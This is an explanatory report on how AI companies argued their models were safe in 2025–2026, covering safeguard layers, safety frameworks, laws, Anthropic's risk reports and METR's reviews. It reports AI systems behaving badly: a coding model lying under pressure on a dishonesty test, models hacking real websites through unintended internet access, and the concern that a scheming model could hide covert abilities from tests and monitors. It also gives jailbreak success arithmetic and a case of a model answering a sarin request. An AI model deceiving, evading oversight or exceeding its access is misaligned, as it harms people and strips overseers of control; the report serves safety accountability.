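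In Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), he welcomed the admission as probably true and repeated that OpenAI had never ruled out the same danger for o3. He also noted that OpenAI was now relying on safeguards for its safety claim for the first time. The new argument has different premises from the old one:

1. The model may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. Safeguards stop people from getting that help through the company's service.
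3. Security stops those people from stealing the model's weights and running it without safeguards.

This removes much of the June dispute, at least for biology. Once a company has conceded that its model may have the ability, it no longer needs to show that its thresholds are right or that it drew out the model's full ability. It now has to show that its safeguards hold against people trying to break them.

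OpenAI reported that the model's training alone produced a safe response to 87.9% of prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs who were trying to get dangerous biological information. It also published figures for two automated monitors that back up the training. A fast classifier catches 96% of conversations about biology. A reasoning model then checks those conversations for dangerous content, and it caught 83.8% in a deliberately difficult test.

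As an illustration, if these rates applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of hard prompts would get a dangerous answer (0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838)). Someone who tried 50 prompts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success. This is the same arithmetic as pass@k, but with an attacker making the attempts. In practice the layers are unlikely to fail independently, since a trick that works once may work repeatedly.

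Building a weapon takes far more than one dangerous answer. OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use, which would give the company time to notice and ban the account. Stein-Perlman thought the weakest assumption in this argument was that users could not keep getting past the safeguards, and he expected banned users to open other accounts. OpenAI said it had measures to prevent this. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had found weaknesses in the safeguards before release, and OpenAI had fixed them, but it was unclear how hard it would be to find another.

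Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company said the model had reached its early-warning level for biological and similar weapons, and that it needed to study the model further to determine whether it had reached the threshold itself. It described the model's limits at the key bottlenecks in almost the same words it had used to justify ruling the capability out for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time it declined to rule the capability out, mainly because of a new exercise in which 15 experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would help. The experts judged the benefit over web searches substantial at some stages, but the company published none of their estimates. It also did not publish the internal safety case on which it based the release.

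xAI took longer. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, although it had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. On 20 August it published both xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and a safety framework. In the framework, xAI (2025) described filters that block help with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. It would accept the risk of releasing a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. Stein-Perlman objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that a low average is little comfort if an attacker can find one method that works every time.

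None of this shows that his June post changed anyone's mind. OpenAI described its safeguards as building on more than a year of work. Both companies also still used the old argument for cyberattacks, with OpenAI clearing ChatGPT Agent and Google DeepMind clearing Deep Think because the models had performed too poorly on the tests.

### His verdict on the new claims

On 27 August, Stein-Perlman reviewed all four companies in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). He assessed security on a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which SL5 is the highest level. He thought current models needed SL3 security, because criminals might steal and publish their weights.

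| Company | Stopping misuse through its service | Stopping theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence that it is fairly robust, short of a full safety case | Adequate if true, but the standard excludes many insiders |
| OpenAI | Much the same, with somewhat weaker evidence | No substantive information; he guessed slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Claim of SL2 credible, but SL2 too low |
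| xAI | Vague and doubtful | Claim to stop motivated non-state attackers "very implausible" |

The exclusion in Anthropic's standard covers insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that handle the weights. Stein-Perlman pointed out that an outsider can often hack an insider's account, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Anthropic had added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and he presumed it could not have met the old one. His doubts about xAI's filters came partly from trying them. After the company announced its safeguards, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped.

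He worried more about models that pursue their own goals and about theft by states than about misuse through a company's own service, and he judged the companies much less prepared for those dangers. He thought misuse was comparatively easy to prevent, and he expected everyone to notice the problem before it became catastrophic. If the companies struggled to prevent it, he thought that was a bad sign for how they would handle the harder problems.

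### xAI's breach and the end of AI Lab Watch

xAI had also set a limit for loss of control, the risk that a model escapes human direction. It would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In one question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

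Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model. xAI said that this did not "pose serious concerns", because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also argued that the model posed a low risk because it was less capable than Grok 4 in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The framework made no exception for coding models or weaker models, and xAI did not acknowledge exceeding its own limit.

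Stein-Perlman pointed out the breach in an addition to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He did not think the breach made the model dangerous, because he thought the test had almost nothing to do with loss of control and a model that was hiding its goals could pass it easily. But xAI had chosen the test itself and had set its own very generous limit. The Information reported the violation at the end of September and quoted him as saying that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". That is a little unfair, because xAI had published the figure, though it left readers to compare it with the limit themselves.

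Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch around this time, though The Information still described him as running it. His forum profile later listed the site as previous work and researching donation opportunities as his new occupation. In October he published a post about how political donations can affect a person's career.

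## How the companies' reports changed from autumn 2025 to December 2026

In August 2025, two months after Stein-Perlman's post, Tegan McCaslin and co-authors published STREAM, a checklist of what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological evals. They consulted experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Some of the items match what Stein-Perlman had asked for, including an explanation of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

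McCaslin then applied the checklist with Tom Reed and Luca Righetti, whose critique of o1-preview had preceded Stein-Perlman's. In October 2025 they published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which covers the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evals, two of them independently judged whether the company had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The three then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

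They found large gaps in all three reports. Counting criteria met only in part, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one eval, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one eval and 8 of 22 for another. The companies could have improved considerably by copying each other, since 16 of the 23 criteria had been partly or fully met by at least one of them. But none of the three gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or specified what results would have overturned its conclusion.

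Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how the results would combine into a decision, so it did not meet the criterion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti suggested that companies name in advance a set of results that would indicate higher risk, without binding themselves to it. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally, so it would only have needed to publish them.

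Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter. When the three researchers added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's six question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three sets and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one set, which favoured the model. OpenAI had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the version the test's makers recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

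A company can do well on the STREAM checklist and still reason badly, because the criteria mostly concern disclosure. The checklist also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, so Anthropic got no credit for its trial with human participants.

### Legal duties to report

California and the European Union have made some reporting compulsory. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

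The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office its framework and reports on its most capable models. In each report, the company must justify accepting the model's risks and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to Stein-Perlman's request that companies say what would change their minds, but the company gives its answer to a regulator and need not publish it in full.

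Neither law sets a test score at which a model counts as dangerous. SB 53 requires companies to keep their own commitments, which gives them a reason to avoid making precise ones.

xAI's framework did become less precise over this period, though there is no evidence that the fines were the reason. xAI (2025) updated the framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the law. A new version from xAI (2026), effective 30 June, adopts the vocabulary of the EU Code.

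| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No number |
| Honesty under pressure | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | No number |
| Cyberattacks | xAI's models are below a human professional, so basic refusals are enough | Frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift"; xAI lists refusal training, filters and monitoring |
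| Condition for release | The two limits above | xAI determines that the risks are acceptable |

xAI is more candid about cyberattacks in its new framework. In December, it used outside assessments to argue that Grok lacked dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and readers could tell that a test on which Grok matched a professional would overturn that argument. Six months later, xAI accepted that models of this kind could help attackers, much as OpenAI had done for biology in summer 2025. But readers cannot tell from the new framework when xAI would consider a risk too high. xAI mentions "risk tiers" without defining them and no longer names the tests it uses. It also dropped the honesty limit that its coding model had broken in August 2025.

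Anthropic kept its voluntary policy and wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, called the framework weaker and complained that it contained nothing binding on internal use of models. He also criticised the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic gave up its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

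Frameworks were already vague before these changes. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The scores measure written promises against a demanding standard, so a company could test its models more or less carefully than its score suggests.

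### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic began publishing risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models was very low but not fully negligible. They explained that the company published the report as practice for possible future obligations under its scaling policy. METR reviewed the draft and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day.

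Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 was broader. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Like the 2025 eval reports, this section made a claim about capabilities, and METR (2026) raised much the same objection in May that Stein-Perlman had raised to the earlier claims. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

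Much of METR's criticism concerned Anthropic's internal survey on how staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's overall argument did not allow for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

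METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR took the planned changes into account in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate.

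The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of them, "Model 2", was for internal use only, so readers would not have learned about it from a system card for a public release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld.

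By then, ordinary tests revealed little about how close a model was to automating AI research. Anthropic's clearest evals were saturated and no longer registered improvements. Outside testers had a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged from several kinds of evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it did not have enough hard tests to make a rule-out argument like those of 2025.

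Anthropic instead estimated how much AI was speeding up its own research. It told the public that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

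The public claim improves on the reports of 2025 because a clear number would overturn it. But the estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain by much more than that about how to interpret the evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

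Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That conclusion depends heavily on the new wording, because it would be hard to rule out that a model that may give significant uplift meets the old threshold.

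Anthropic disclosed the change near the start of the report. The new threshold could also be better, since a shortage of experts may prevent most attempts. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable as the main scenario but worried that Anthropic would overlook other ways a model could help. He now expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even in cases they believe should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

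Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had very strong biological safeguards because it had seen concerning results in uplift trials, and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He linked the safeguards to test results more directly than Anthropic had for Opus 4. But The Next Web noted that Anthropic had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model during the year.

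### Ruling out misalignment

Stein-Perlman's post was about what people could do with a model, while much of the August report concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment in a series of numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and carry out something harmful without revealing it. As evidence, Anthropic cited the models' poor results on tests of hidden reasoning and of disguising their actions. It also claimed that serious misalignment that shows up across many situations would probably have been found already, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

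Anthropic acknowledged that many of the later claims would fail if the first one were false. From this, readers can tell which claim matters most, but not what test result would refute it. Taken at face value, Anthropic's claims would have implied a "very low" overall risk, but it rated the risk "low" because of its uncertainty.

Mowshowitz thought the first claim was probably true but the evidence for it was weak, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a problem. During one eval, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review after similar trouble at OpenAI.

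METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

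Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. If a model is considered safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, the case again depends on showing what it cannot do, which gets harder as models become more capable, as METR had found with Mythos 5.

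Google DeepMind made a more formal argument of this kind in 2025, in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be able both to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and to understand its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

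Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in any release decision. DeepMind had also not defined "severe harm", and the reviewers wanted it to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument.

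The reviewers also disputed the premise that harm on this scale requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The examples show that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change. But the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, and DeepMind had elsewhere reserved that term for incidents that significantly harm humanity.

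### Outside auditing

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to companies' confidential information could provide the accountability Stein-Perlman had asked for. They argued that publishing more could not solve the problem alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

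The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. The proposal also includes rules against companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a body to audit the auditors.

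After the October review, Anthropic gave METR much greater access. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to take much of METR's verdict on trust.

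Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, joining Anthropic in a pilot assessment early in 2026. The assessment, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), dealt with the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, so it did not check the companies' claims about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, let reviewers examine sensitive material in confidence. A paper could not claim that a model was below a threshold of concern on the basis of material that even these reviewers could not see. The rule would apply to conference papers but not to companies' system cards.

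Ordinary test results are often hard to reproduce as well. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published AI test results, mostly unrelated to dangerous capabilities. They found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the length of answer allowed. Where developers and outsiders had both reported results, the developers gave none of these details and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. Elicitation is also hard to judge without these details.

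Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thought that much of the talk about auditing was premature. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address the first problem. An auditor can find a miscounted survey response, as METR did, but has no agreed way to check Anthropic's judgement that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".
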